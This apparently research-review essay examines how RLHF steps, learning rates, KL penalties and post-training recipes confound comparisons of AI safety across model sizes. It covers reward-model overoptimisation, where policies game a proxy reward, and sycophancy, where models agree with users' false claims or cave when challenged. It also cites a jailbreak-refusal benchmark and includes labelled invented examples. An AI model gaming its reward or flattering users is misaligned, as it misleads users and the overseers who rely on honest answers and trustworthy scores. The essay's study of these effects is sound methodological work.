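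The learning rate may also have differed between model sizes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* sets the learning rates for its preference models as a fraction of the pretraining rate, for example one hundredth. If the RLHF runs followed the same convention, the larger models were trained at lower learning rates, since pretraining rates usually fall with size. The same number of steps would then represent a different amount of training at each size. Even with identical learning rates, equal numbers of steps need not produce equal KL divergence from the starting model.

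Hoffmann and colleagues' objection to reading a short run's result from the middle of a longer one could also apply to these checkpoints if the RLHF learning rate decayed over the run. The 50-step checkpoint would then differ from a model whose developers had planned to stop at 50 steps. With a constant learning rate, the two would be equivalent.

The grid is good evidence that the amount of RLHF changed the apparent effect of model size, at least under Anthropic's settings. It is weaker evidence for a threshold at any particular size.

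### Later evidence with fewer controls

The 22B threshold did not hold as a general rule. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested seven models from 355M to 70B parameters on Winogender and parts of BBQ. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8B parameters, became less biased when instructed. On BBQ it also did better than all three Llama-2 models, the largest of which was 18 times its size. In contrast, the instruction didn't help Ganguli and colleagues' 3.5B model on Winogender. Liu and colleagues scored that test differently, counting an answer as fair if it began with "they", "their" or "them". Still, training probably explains much of the gap, and Liu and colleagues credit Phi-3's safety fine-tuning.

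Liu and colleagues then propose 3.8B as the new threshold, which has the same weakness. Their models below that size were two versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and the 1B OLMo, which also came from other developers and had different training. They acknowledge that no open models shared one architecture or training procedure across the range of sizes they wanted. Their result shows that a model can correct itself with fewer than 22B parameters, but it doesn't establish the minimum.

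A hiring study has a similar problem. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name. Llama-3.1-8B favored applicants with distinctively Black names by 3.01 percentage points, while the gap for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.16 points, indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues suggest that the effect of alignment training may vary with scale. But Meta released the larger model four months later, under a new version number, and may also have changed the post-training. In Ganguli and colleagues' admission test, a single model's result moved by 25 points during one RLHF run. The tests aren't directly comparable, but a difference of 3 points between two separately trained models could easily come from post-training alone.

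*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten base models, which have had only pretraining, with their post-trained versions. This grid has only two levels of post-training, none and the amount the developer chose. Post-training increased the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, to about five times its original size, and increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The base models showed only small demographic effects, but they also hardly responded to the candidates' qualifications. As with the small models in the admission test, a small racial difference may mean only that the application had little effect on the model's decision.

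*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) added model size to this kind of comparison. In its test, the user describes a coin as fair, and the paper measures how far the model's predictions tilt towards an outcome that leads to a harmless task. Base models showed almost no tilt at any size, except for a mild one at 72B. In the post-trained models, the tilt grew with size within each family, apart from one small Gemma model where it was slightly negative. This is again an interaction, since size mattered only after post-training. But there were no checkpoints between the base and post-trained models, so it is unclear whether larger models respond more strongly to the same post-training or whether their developers gave them more of it.

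## Reward-model overoptimisation: equal steps are not equal amounts of training

Ganguli and colleagues compared model sizes at equal numbers of RLHF steps, which may not be equal amounts of training. This matters a lot for reward-model overoptimisation, in which a policy's answers improve at first and then get worse while their reward-model score keeps rising. Suppose that after 1,000 steps a small policy is well past its best point and a large one has just reached its own. The large one will look more robust, even if both go through the same rise and fall.

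Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Gold and proxy reward models

To track overoptimisation, researchers need to know how good the answers really are at many points in training, and asking people every time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6B reward model that OpenAI had already trained on human preferences. They called it the gold model and defined its scores as the true quality of the answers.

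The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models, from 3M to 3B parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the proxies. They never used the gold score as a reward, so they could use it to check whether the policies' answers were still improving.

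They did this in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the proxy selects the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. The second was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update.

Gao and colleagues illustrate best-of-n sampling with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers from a 1.2B policy, a 12M proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold score went back up to 0.55. Gold scores on single questions are noisy, but their average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls as n increases.

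### Where the peak comes from

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. They used the square root, d = √KL, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

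For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed this law:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The logarithm is natural, and α and β are constants that they fitted to the data. (This β is unrelated to the β that multiplies the KL penalty.) The law probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but elsewhere it fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

The gold score peaks where the slope of R is zero:

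$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right), \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta\, d^{*}$$

The peak's position depends only on the ratio of α to β. The law also implies that the gain falls to zero when d reaches e times d*, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the policy gives worse answers than it did before RLHF.

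Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects answers drifting away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Their results with different proxy sizes are consistent with this. With the policy kept at 1.2B, one value of α worked for every proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. With α = 1, a fall in β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raise the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1. The size of the reward model therefore has a large effect on how far a policy can be trained before the gain starts to fall.

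### Policy size made little difference at equal KL divergence

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters, both trained against the same 12M proxy. The gold scores of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. A 3B proxy gave similar results. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimise substantially faster.

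The 6B policy did start with a higher gold score, and it gained less from training. By the formulas above, two policies that peak at the same d have the same ratio of α to β, and the one with the smaller gain has the smaller β. Both constants must therefore be smaller for the 6B policy, by about the same factor. To explain this, Gao and colleagues suggest viewing RLHF as reweighting the answers that the starting policy already gives. A larger policy may just be a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from. Its answers would then start out better, but the reward model's errors would still affect it about as much.

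According to a footnote, the 6B policy had a lower KL divergence than the 1.2B policy after the same number of steps. So the two policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence but after different numbers of steps. Gao and colleagues don't explain why the larger policy's KL divergence grew more slowly. This may be a property of larger models, or it may come from the learning rate and other settings.

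### The same two policies compared by steps and by KL divergence

The scores in this example are invented. Suppose that a small policy and a large one both follow the law with α = 1 and β = 0.4, and start from the same gold score. Each policy's gold score then peaks at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, a gain of 1.79. Suppose also that d grows in proportion to steps, and that after 1,000 steps the small policy has reached d = 8 and the large one d = 4.48.

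| Invented values | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small policy, distance d | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Small policy, gain in gold score | 1.78 | 1.35 | 0.07 |
| Large policy, distance d | 2.24 | 4.48 | 6.72 |
| Large policy, gain in gold score | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.60 |

Every score in the table comes from the same curve, and size affects only how fast a policy moves along it. A team that compared the two policies at 1,000 steps would find a gain of 1.35 for the small one and 1.79 for the large one, and could wrongly conclude that size protects against overoptimisation. The large policy's advantage would look enormous at 1,500 steps, but at 500 steps the small policy would do better.

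Comparing the two policies at the same d removes the difference. The small policy reaches d = 4.48 after 560 steps, where its gain is 1.79, the same as the large policy's after 1,000 steps. Researchers only need to compute the KL divergence at each saved checkpoint to make this comparison.

Real policies would not match so exactly, because they start from different gold scores and gain different amounts. But equal step counts can mislead about them for the same reason.

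### The KL penalty as a way to stop early

A KL penalty did not solve the problem when Gao and colleagues tried several strengths on a 1.2B policy with a 1.2B proxy. The gold score depended only on the KL divergence that the policy had reached, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, so its gold score levelled off sooner, much as if they had stopped an unpenalised run early.

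A rough calculation shows why a penalty can act this way. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. Call the slope k and the coefficient of the penalty λ. The policy then maximises

$$k\,d - \lambda\, d^2$$

which is largest at d = k/(2λ). Up to that distance, each further move earns more proxy reward than it costs. Doubling λ halves the distance, and so divides the KL divergence by four. The gold score doesn't appear in the calculation at all. Whether the policy stops before, at or after its best point depends on whether the developers happened to choose a suitable λ.

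This makes the penalty a possible confound in comparisons of size. If one policy's proxy reward rises 1.5 times as fast per unit of d as another's, then under the same λ it settles at 1.5 times the distance and 2.25 times the KL divergence. Two teams with different penalties could disagree about whether large models overoptimise more, even if all their policies follow the same curve. If a run ends before the policy settles, the number of steps and the learning rate also affect the distance it reaches.

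In these experiments, the KL penalty also raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so the proxy overstated quality by more. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to other settings, so it doesn't show that KL penalties always act only as early stopping.

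### The limits of KL divergence as a yardstick

KL divergence works less well for comparing different training methods. For best-of-n sampling, one can calculate it exactly from n:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 1,000 answers is only 5.9 nats from the starting policy, and the best of 60,000 is 10 nats away. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score follows a different law, R(d) = d(α − βd), which Gao and colleagues chose from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise. Best-of-n sampling only selects among the starting policy's answers, whereas each reinforcement learning update changes a policy that earlier updates have already changed.

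Some of the movement may also have nothing to do with reward. A policy that started to write "don't" wherever it used to write "do not" would have a higher KL divergence but could get the same scores. Conversely, a dangerous change can add little to the average KL divergence if it affects few prompts. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand, a policy always gives a dangerous answer that originally had a probability of about two in a billion. The KL divergence on that prompt is 20 nats, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.02 nats.

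The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy score. Reinforcement learning still had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores early on, and it reached a higher peak gold score. So even for one pair of methods, the comparison depends on which quantity is matched.

Equal KL divergence can also hide a difference in how often developers updated the reward model. If they retrain it on fresh data k times at equal distances, and each stage follows the same law, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gain is

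$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

In the invented example, the small policy gained 1.35 at d = 8 with one reward model. With two reward models, each used for a distance of 4, the formula gives a gain of 3.56. The paper derives this formula from its law but does not test it. Still, the formula suggests that a large model whose developers refreshed the reward model could look more robust than a small one at the same KL divergence, for reasons unrelated to size.

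Gao and colleagues are also cautious about the policy-size result. They tested only two sizes, mostly with default PPO settings, and say that other settings might produce different trends. The gold model also can't show where human labellers prefer the wrong answer. They considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and expected that the laws might not hold for models that can. Models have become much more capable since 2022, so a result from 1.2B and 6B GPT-3 models may not hold for today's models.

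### When the reward model grows with the policy

Earlier in 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had trained policies over a much wider range of sizes for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used seven sizes from 13M to 52B parameters. At every size, they set the RLHF learning rate to one hundredth of the pretraining rate and the KL penalty coefficient to 0.001.

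Ganguli and colleagues, also at Anthropic, may have used the same rule. If they did, and if Anthropic's pretraining learning rates fell with model size according to the exponent of −0.31 that *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* found, the 52B policy's learning rate would have been about a thirteenth of the 13M policy's.

The penalty would have done little to even this out. KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, which kept the total penalty below 0.1 points of reward. On the scale of Anthropic's reward models (which it called preference models), a difference of 0.1 points between two answers corresponds to a 52.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. Bai and colleagues say the penalty might have been completely unnecessary.

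To study overoptimisation, the researchers split the human preference data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained policies against one model and checked them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training and then diverged, with the model used for training giving the higher score. The researchers trained every policy against a 52B preference model in one set of runs, and against a preference model of the policy's own size in another.

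With the 52B preference model, reward again rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence, and the lines for different policy sizes were roughly parallel. This agrees fairly well with the small effect of policy size that Gao and colleagues found later. When the preference models matched the policies in size, training against the smaller preference models eventually gave poor results, as judged by the 52B model. Anyone who saw only these matched-size runs could blame small policies for a failure that came partly from small preference models. Gao and colleagues found less overoptimisation with larger proxy reward models, which makes it more likely that the small preference models contributed.

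Small policies were also generally harder to keep stable, and Bai and colleagues stopped some runs early. They think a likely cause is that almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52B models, so a small policy's answers were unlike those the preference models had been trained to score. Relying on 52B conversations is again a choice about training data, and it would favor the largest model in any comparison.

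### Capability loss in small models

Bai and colleagues used the same models for an often-cited test of whether safety training reduces capabilities. They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and text completion, before and after RLHF. The smaller models got worse, an effect the paper calls an alignment tax. The 13B and 52B models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed about the same when it included some. RLHF also hurt small models and helped large ones on Python programming problems, though Bai and colleagues left out the 3B model because they couldn't train it stably.

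Bai and colleagues warn that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. That is good advice for anyone using the same training recipe, but the result doesn't establish that small models have to lose capability when they become safer. They note that the feedback data suited the 52B models best. They also found that listing the answer choices in the prompt tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores, which exaggerates the contrast on some benchmarks.

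The amount of training could be another cause. Bai and colleagues plot benchmark accuracy against model size without matching the models on KL divergence. If the small policies had higher learning rates relative to what they could tolerate, they may have moved further from their starting points and lost more of what they had learned. Unstable training may also have contributed. PPO can reuse each batch of answers several times, and Bai and colleagues found that more reuse usually made training more stable. They used each batch only once in their main runs across sizes, which may have hurt the small models most. A test at equal KL divergence, or with settings tuned for the small models, would show how much of the loss remains.

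### The same penalty, different distances

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models, which are open research models, with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained each combination of size and method with seven values of β, the coefficient that limits movement away from the starting model. All 63 combinations used a learning rate of 5e-7 and one epoch of about 720 steps. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

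With all three methods, the 1B model reached much higher KL divergence than the larger models at the same β, and it showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation and hardly overoptimised at all with IPO. So the same β did not produce the same KL divergence across model sizes. Neither did the same number of steps in Gao and colleagues' runs, where the smaller model also reached a higher KL divergence.

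The law R(d) = d(α − β log d) fitted these results well, with the judged win rate in place of the gold score. A law with the same form as the one for best-of-n sampling fitted about equally well. Distance along one curve probably explains only part of the difference between sizes, because the two larger models did much better than the 1B model, whose decline began almost at once. Gao and colleagues' finding of nearly equal peaks may not hold for these methods or for models this weak.

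Rafailov and colleagues also looked at a particular shortcut. People often prefer longer summaries, so a model can learn to prefer length itself. For each model they compared how much more probable an answer had become during training with how long the answer was, and used R², the share of the variation that length explains. They fitted

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

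where |y| is the length of the answer, γ is a fitted slope and ε is whatever length fails to explain.

R² was higher for smaller models, most clearly the 1B model. It was also higher at every size when a stronger penalty kept the KL divergence small. Rafailov and colleagues propose that a model whose capacity is limited by its size or KL budget relies more on simple features such as length. Whatever the reason, a large model with a strong penalty could depend on length about as much as a smaller model with a weak one. A study that varied only size or only the penalty would not show how much the other affects this dependence.

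In these experiments, a tight penalty reduced overoptimisation as measured by win rate but made the models rely more on length, so it isn't simply the safe choice. A comparison across sizes could therefore favour different models depending on the penalty and on which of these two problems the researchers measured.

### Learning rates that work only with a penalty

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, used the same three Pythia sizes and the same summarisation task, but with reinforcement learning. They compared the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many possible answers. The bonus doesn't refer to the starting model, so it doesn't pull the policy back when it drifts. They tried six strengths of the bonus and found these results:

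| Model size | KL penalty, learning rate 1e-6 | Entropy bonus, 1e-6 | Entropy bonus, 1e-7 | Entropy bonus, 5e-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | stable | overoptimised | stable | not tested |
| 2.8B | stable | overoptimised | overoptimised | overoptimised |
| 6.9B | stable | overoptimised | stable | not tested |

With the KL penalty, a single learning rate worked at every size, so a fixed-recipe comparison would have shown no problem. Without the penalty, the usable rate depended on size but did not consistently rise or fall as models grew. A team that used 1e-7 would conclude that training becomes less stable with size if it tested only the two smaller models, and more stable if it tested only the two larger ones.

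The low learning rate, not the entropy bonus, probably prevented collapse in the stable runs. For the 1B model at a learning rate of 1e-7, Çağatan and Akgün got similar win rates without the bonus. For the 2.8B model, even a very tight limit on the size of each PPO update did not help.

These results are also evidence against using KL divergence as a universal measure of safe training. The 1B and 6.9B models moved steadily away from their starting points without collapsing, but the 2.8B model had overoptimised severely at similar KL divergence. Under the KL penalty, the 6.9B model stayed stable and its KL divergence stayed small. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the safe amount of KL divergence depends on the model.

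That conflicts with the nearly equal peaks in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but the evidence for it is thin. Çağatan and Akgün ran each combination of settings once, and they say that chance could explain some of the odd behavior at 2.8B. They also built their reward models from supervised fine-tuned models. If each policy had a reward model of its own size, as in some of Anthropic's runs, the runs differed in reward model as well as policy size. Repeated runs with one shared reward model would better test whether the safe amount of KL divergence depends on the policy's size.

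### Larger policies that peak sooner

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. That seems right about the general pattern of rise and fall, but recent and older studies disagree about which model sizes reach overoptimisation first.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models from 0.5B to 72B parameters on mathematical reasoning. Larger models improved more for the same post-training resources, although this advantage shrank as size increased. A formula fitted to models of up to 32B accurately predicted the 72B model's learning efficiency. These results measure task performance, and a policy can improve quickly without moving far in KL divergence. They are still a reason to doubt that larger models always get less out of each step, which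 the 6B policy's slower movement in 2022 might suggest.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a clearer reversal. Its reward models are language models that judge answers in writing, either directly or after some reasoning. It trained policies from 0.6B to 8B parameters against a fixed judge and scored them by Elo, with a separate learned model as the reference. When the judge answered directly, larger policies did better throughout the range. When the judge reasoned first, the 8B policy reached the highest peak but declined much sooner than the others:

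| Policy size | Approximate step of the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | near the end of the run |
| 4B | 320 |
| 8B | 130 |

Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* does not claim to have identified the mechanism. The 8B policy could be overoptimising at a lower KL divergence than the 4B policy, which would be a real difference in how much optimisation it can take. Or it could be moving about 2.5 times as fast and peaking at the same KL divergence. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop would deal with the faster movement but would not raise the amount of optimisation the policy can take. Plotting the same scores against KL divergence would help distinguish the two explanations.

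## Sycophancy in released model families whose post-training differs by size

Ganguli et al. and Gao et al. trained their own models, so they could record steps or KL divergence at each size. In many safety comparisons, researchers instead download the small, medium and large chat models of one family, give them the same test, and plot the scores against the number of parameters. This takes less work, but the plot also reflects anything the developer did differently at each size, and developers' reports describe large differences.

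### What developers change along with size

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers eight models. Six are ordinary ("dense") models with 0.6B to 32B parameters. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One uses 3B of its 30B parameters, and the other uses 22B of its 235B.

The 32B and 235B models went through four stages of post-training. The team fine-tuned them on long worked solutions, ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, fine-tuned them on a mixture of answers with and without written reasoning, and finally ran reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Part of the reward in the last stage came from a reward model fitted to human preferences.

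The six smaller models instead learned by distillation, copying a larger teacher model (the 32B or the 235B). They first imitated the teacher's answers, then wrote their own while training moved their token probabilities towards the teacher's. According to the Qwen team, distillation took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage method and gave better results, so other developers have good reason to use it too. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a later series that also handles images and video, again includes distillation from a stronger teacher among its post-training stages.

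Of the six dense Qwen3 models, the five from 0.6B to 14B are students and the 32B model is one of the possible teachers. A student that copies well will be about as sycophantic as its teacher. A plot of sycophancy against size could therefore be flat even if the small models would have responded very differently to being trained with reinforcement learning themselves. Statistical adjustment can't correct for this, because no small dense model in the family had the four-stage training. Comparing only the five students would hold the training method constant, though perhaps not the teacher.

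Pretraining differed less across sizes. All the Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, and the team used its own scaling laws to predict a good learning rate and batch size for each one. But that amounts to 60,000 tokens per parameter at 0.6B and about 1,100 at 32B.

Differences also arise when every size goes through the same stages. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, took Meta's Llama 3.1 base models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They published their settings in unusual detail:

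| Setting | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | **0.6B to 14B, 30B mixture** | **32B, 235B mixture** |
| Post-training method | distillation | four stages |
| **Tülu 3** | **8B** | **70B** |
| Fine-tuning learning rate | 5e-6 | 2e-6 |
| DPO learning rate | 5e-7 | 2e-7 |
| DPO preference pairs | 271,409 | 334,302 |
| Reinforcement learning rate | 3e-7 | 1e-7 |
| Reinforcement learning batch size | 224 | 640 |

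The 70B model was trained with lower learning rates throughout than the 8B model, and on more preference data from a slightly different mixture of sources. Lambert and colleagues also used different KL penalties in reinforcement learning. The coefficient was 0.05 for the 8B model, but the paper gives 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another for the 70B model, so anyone trying to match the penalties would have to ask which is correct.

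Lambert and colleagues chose the learning rates for fine-tuning by a search. For DPO, they lowered the 70B rate, partly because this is common practice with larger models, and then tried a few values. On one data mixture, 5e-7 beat 2e-7 by 1.6 points of average benchmark score, but on the final mixture 2e-7 won by 3.2 points. Some of these differences could be noise. Three 70B fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed scored between 70.0 and 72.6, while five 8B runs stayed within 0.3 points of each other. They kept the best run at each size.

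### How the stage changes the size comparison

Lambert and colleagues scored the models after every stage, so one can see how the apparent effect of size changes during post-training. Their overall safety score averages six tests, mostly of whether a model refuses harmful requests. One of the six consists of 300 jailbreak prompts. Higher scores are safer:

| Stage | Overall, 8B | Overall, 70B | Jailbreak test, 8B | Jailbreak test, 70B |
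|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 93.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 | 93.7 |
| After DPO | 87.2 | 89.0 | 69.7 | 69.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 85.5 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 67.7 |

After DPO, the two sizes scored about the same on the jailbreak test. In the final models, the 70B was 5.7 points ahead, because the 8B lost 7.7 points during reinforcement learning and the 70B lost only 1.3. The 70B may have lost less because it is larger. But its KL divergence also stayed well below 1 during that stage, which Lambert and colleagues think is probably due to the lower learning rate. When they tried a higher rate, they found that KL divergence could explode early in the run and lower the scores. With 300 prompts, a difference of five or six points could also be partly due to chance.

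The 405B model in the same family had a final overall score of 86.7, compared with 85.5 for the smallest of the three released models and 88.3 for the middle one. The scores show no consistent trend with size.

### Early and later results on sycophancy

Sycophancy is one of the risks that Canale listed as growing with size. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) also write in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that it tends to rise with scale and often grows stronger after training on human preferences. They cite several papers for the effect of scale, including the 2022 study by Perez and colleagues that led Anthropic to control for RLHF steps.

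*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested four sizes of Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. The models could tell that a simple sum was wrong when they saw it alone, but agreed with it when the user said it was right. The researchers then fine-tuned all four sizes on five parts synthetic examples, in which the truth of a claim didn't depend on the user's opinion, to one part original instruction data. Afterward, the larger models stopped agreeing with the user's incorrect sums, but the 8B model didn't.

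The paper suggests that the method may need a large enough model. The amount of fine-tuning that suited the larger models may also have been wrong for the 8B model. If so, a search over settings at 8B might have found an amount that worked.

More recent evidence is less uniform. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, states that sycophancy varies with the preference data, the training setup and how researchers build the task. Another 2026 study reports the opposite size trend from the early work.

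### Five Qwen models from three generations

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, mainly wanted to find the individual neurons that control behaviors such as refusal. Along the way, they compared sycophancy across five Qwen models. Their measure uses the scores that a model gives to possible first words of its answer. If a user states something false and asks for confirmation, a high score for "No" relative to "Yes" indicates resistance. From these scores they derive a number called the gap separation, and a larger value means stronger resistance:

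| Model | Parameters | Gap separation | Feed-forward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 2.59 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 6.42 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 13.09 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 13.72 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14B | 19.34 | 0.23 |

Liu, Li and Wu conclude that larger models resist sycophancy more and that the gap separation grows roughly with the logarithm of size. A straight line through the five points rises by about 5.8 for each doubling of parameters and accounts for 86% of the variation.

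But the smallest model belongs to the newest generation and the two largest belong to the oldest. If Qwen's newer training had made its models more agreeable, the line would also slope upwards. The two 4B models show how much generation can matter. Their gap separations differ by 6.7, which is more than the line predicts for a doubling in size.

Comparing sizes only within a generation roughly adjusts for generation, as Ho adjusted for age. Going from 2B to 4B within Qwen3.5 adds 3.8 points, and going from 7B to 14B within Qwen2.5 adds 5.6. The average is 4.7 per doubling, below the 5.8 from the unadjusted line. At that rate, size would explain about 13 of the 17 points between the smallest and largest models, and generation would explain the rest.

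So the data give some evidence of a real effect of size. But the adjusted figure comes from only two pairs of models, and two models from one generation may still have had different post-training, as the Qwen3 report shows. Generations also differ in pretraining, with Qwen3 trained on twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5.

The last column of the table instead compares what the feed-forward part of a model's last layer adds to the decision with what earlier layers have already contributed. This ratio doesn't rise or fall steadily with size, and Liu, Li and Wu attribute it mainly to the RLHF recipe. That is possible, but the largest change, from 1.06 to 0.23, is between two models of the same generation. Liu, Li and Wu attribute one measure to size and the other to the recipe, even though size and recipe changed together across the five models they compared.

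### First-word scores and actual answers

The trend also looks weaker in the models' written responses. Qwen3.5-2B corrected the user on 52% of 200 false claims and Qwen3-4B on 49%, although the larger model's gap separation was five times as high. On a separate set of 16 prompts, the four larger models each corrected the user on 15 or 16, so that set was too easy to show any trend among them.

In another test, the user challenged the model after it had answered a factual question correctly. The 2B model gave in on 36.7% of questions and the larger Qwen3-4B on 60%. This is weak evidence that capitulation rises with size, because the test had only 30 questions and the two models come from different generations. It does show that the choice of test can change which model looks more sycophantic.

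An experiment on the 2B model suggests why. When Liu, Li and Wu switched off 20 neurons, the model stopped giving in to challenges altogether. Switching off 10 neurons in the same circuit cut its rate of correcting false claims from 51.5% to zero. They interpret these neurons as a circuit for second-guessing whatever came before. Second-guessing a user's false claim leads to a correction, but second-guessing the model's own true answer when the user objects leads to an apology and a wrong answer. Post-training that strengthened this circuit in the larger models of a family would make them look less sycophantic when tested on users' false claims and more sycophantic when tested on challenges to their correct answers.

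### When more optimisation raises sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues ask under what conditions training against a reward model increases sycophancy. They start from the ideal RLHF policy, which reweights the starting model's answers by exp(r/β), where β is the KL penalty coefficient. (Their paper uses the same letter for its inverse.)

Take one prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the starting model's total probability of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, weighted by how likely the starting model is to give each one, and m₀ the same average over the corrections. RLHF multiplies the total weight of the agreeing answers by m₁ and that of the corrections by m₀. The probability of agreeing therefore becomes

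$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

and the change is

$$p' - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Sycophancy on this prompt rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. With a strong penalty, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. With a weak penalty, the exponential gives much more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make m₁ greater than m₀ even if the typical agreeing answer scores badly. The effect of training on sycophancy can therefore reverse as the penalty weakens and optimisation gets stronger.

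As an invented example, suppose every correction scores 1, 90% of agreeing answers score 0, and the other 10% are so charming that they score 3. Corrections score higher on average, by 1 to 0.3. Suppose also that two starting models face these same rewards. One has uncertain knowledge of the facts and agrees with the user half the time, while the other has reliable knowledge and agrees 2% of the time.

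| Invented rate of agreement, % | Before RLHF | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure model | 50 | 45 | 52 | 85 | 99.7 |
| Knowledgeable model | 2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 10 | 86 |
| Difference | 48 | 43 | 50 | 75 | 14 |

With the same reward model and starting points, RLHF makes both models slightly less sycophantic when the penalty β is 2, but more sycophantic when it is 0.5. If the knowledgeable model is the larger one, the apparent benefit of size ranges from 14 to 75 points depending on the penalty.

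The example also illustrates the factor p(1 − p) in the formula. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a starting model is confident in what it knows whatever the user says, this factor is close to zero and the amplification nearly vanishes. Greater size could help in this way, because larger models usually know more. However, the last column shows that strong enough optimisation can overwhelm that confidence. A larger model could also start with a higher p if it is better at picking up the user's opinion and continuing in agreement with it.

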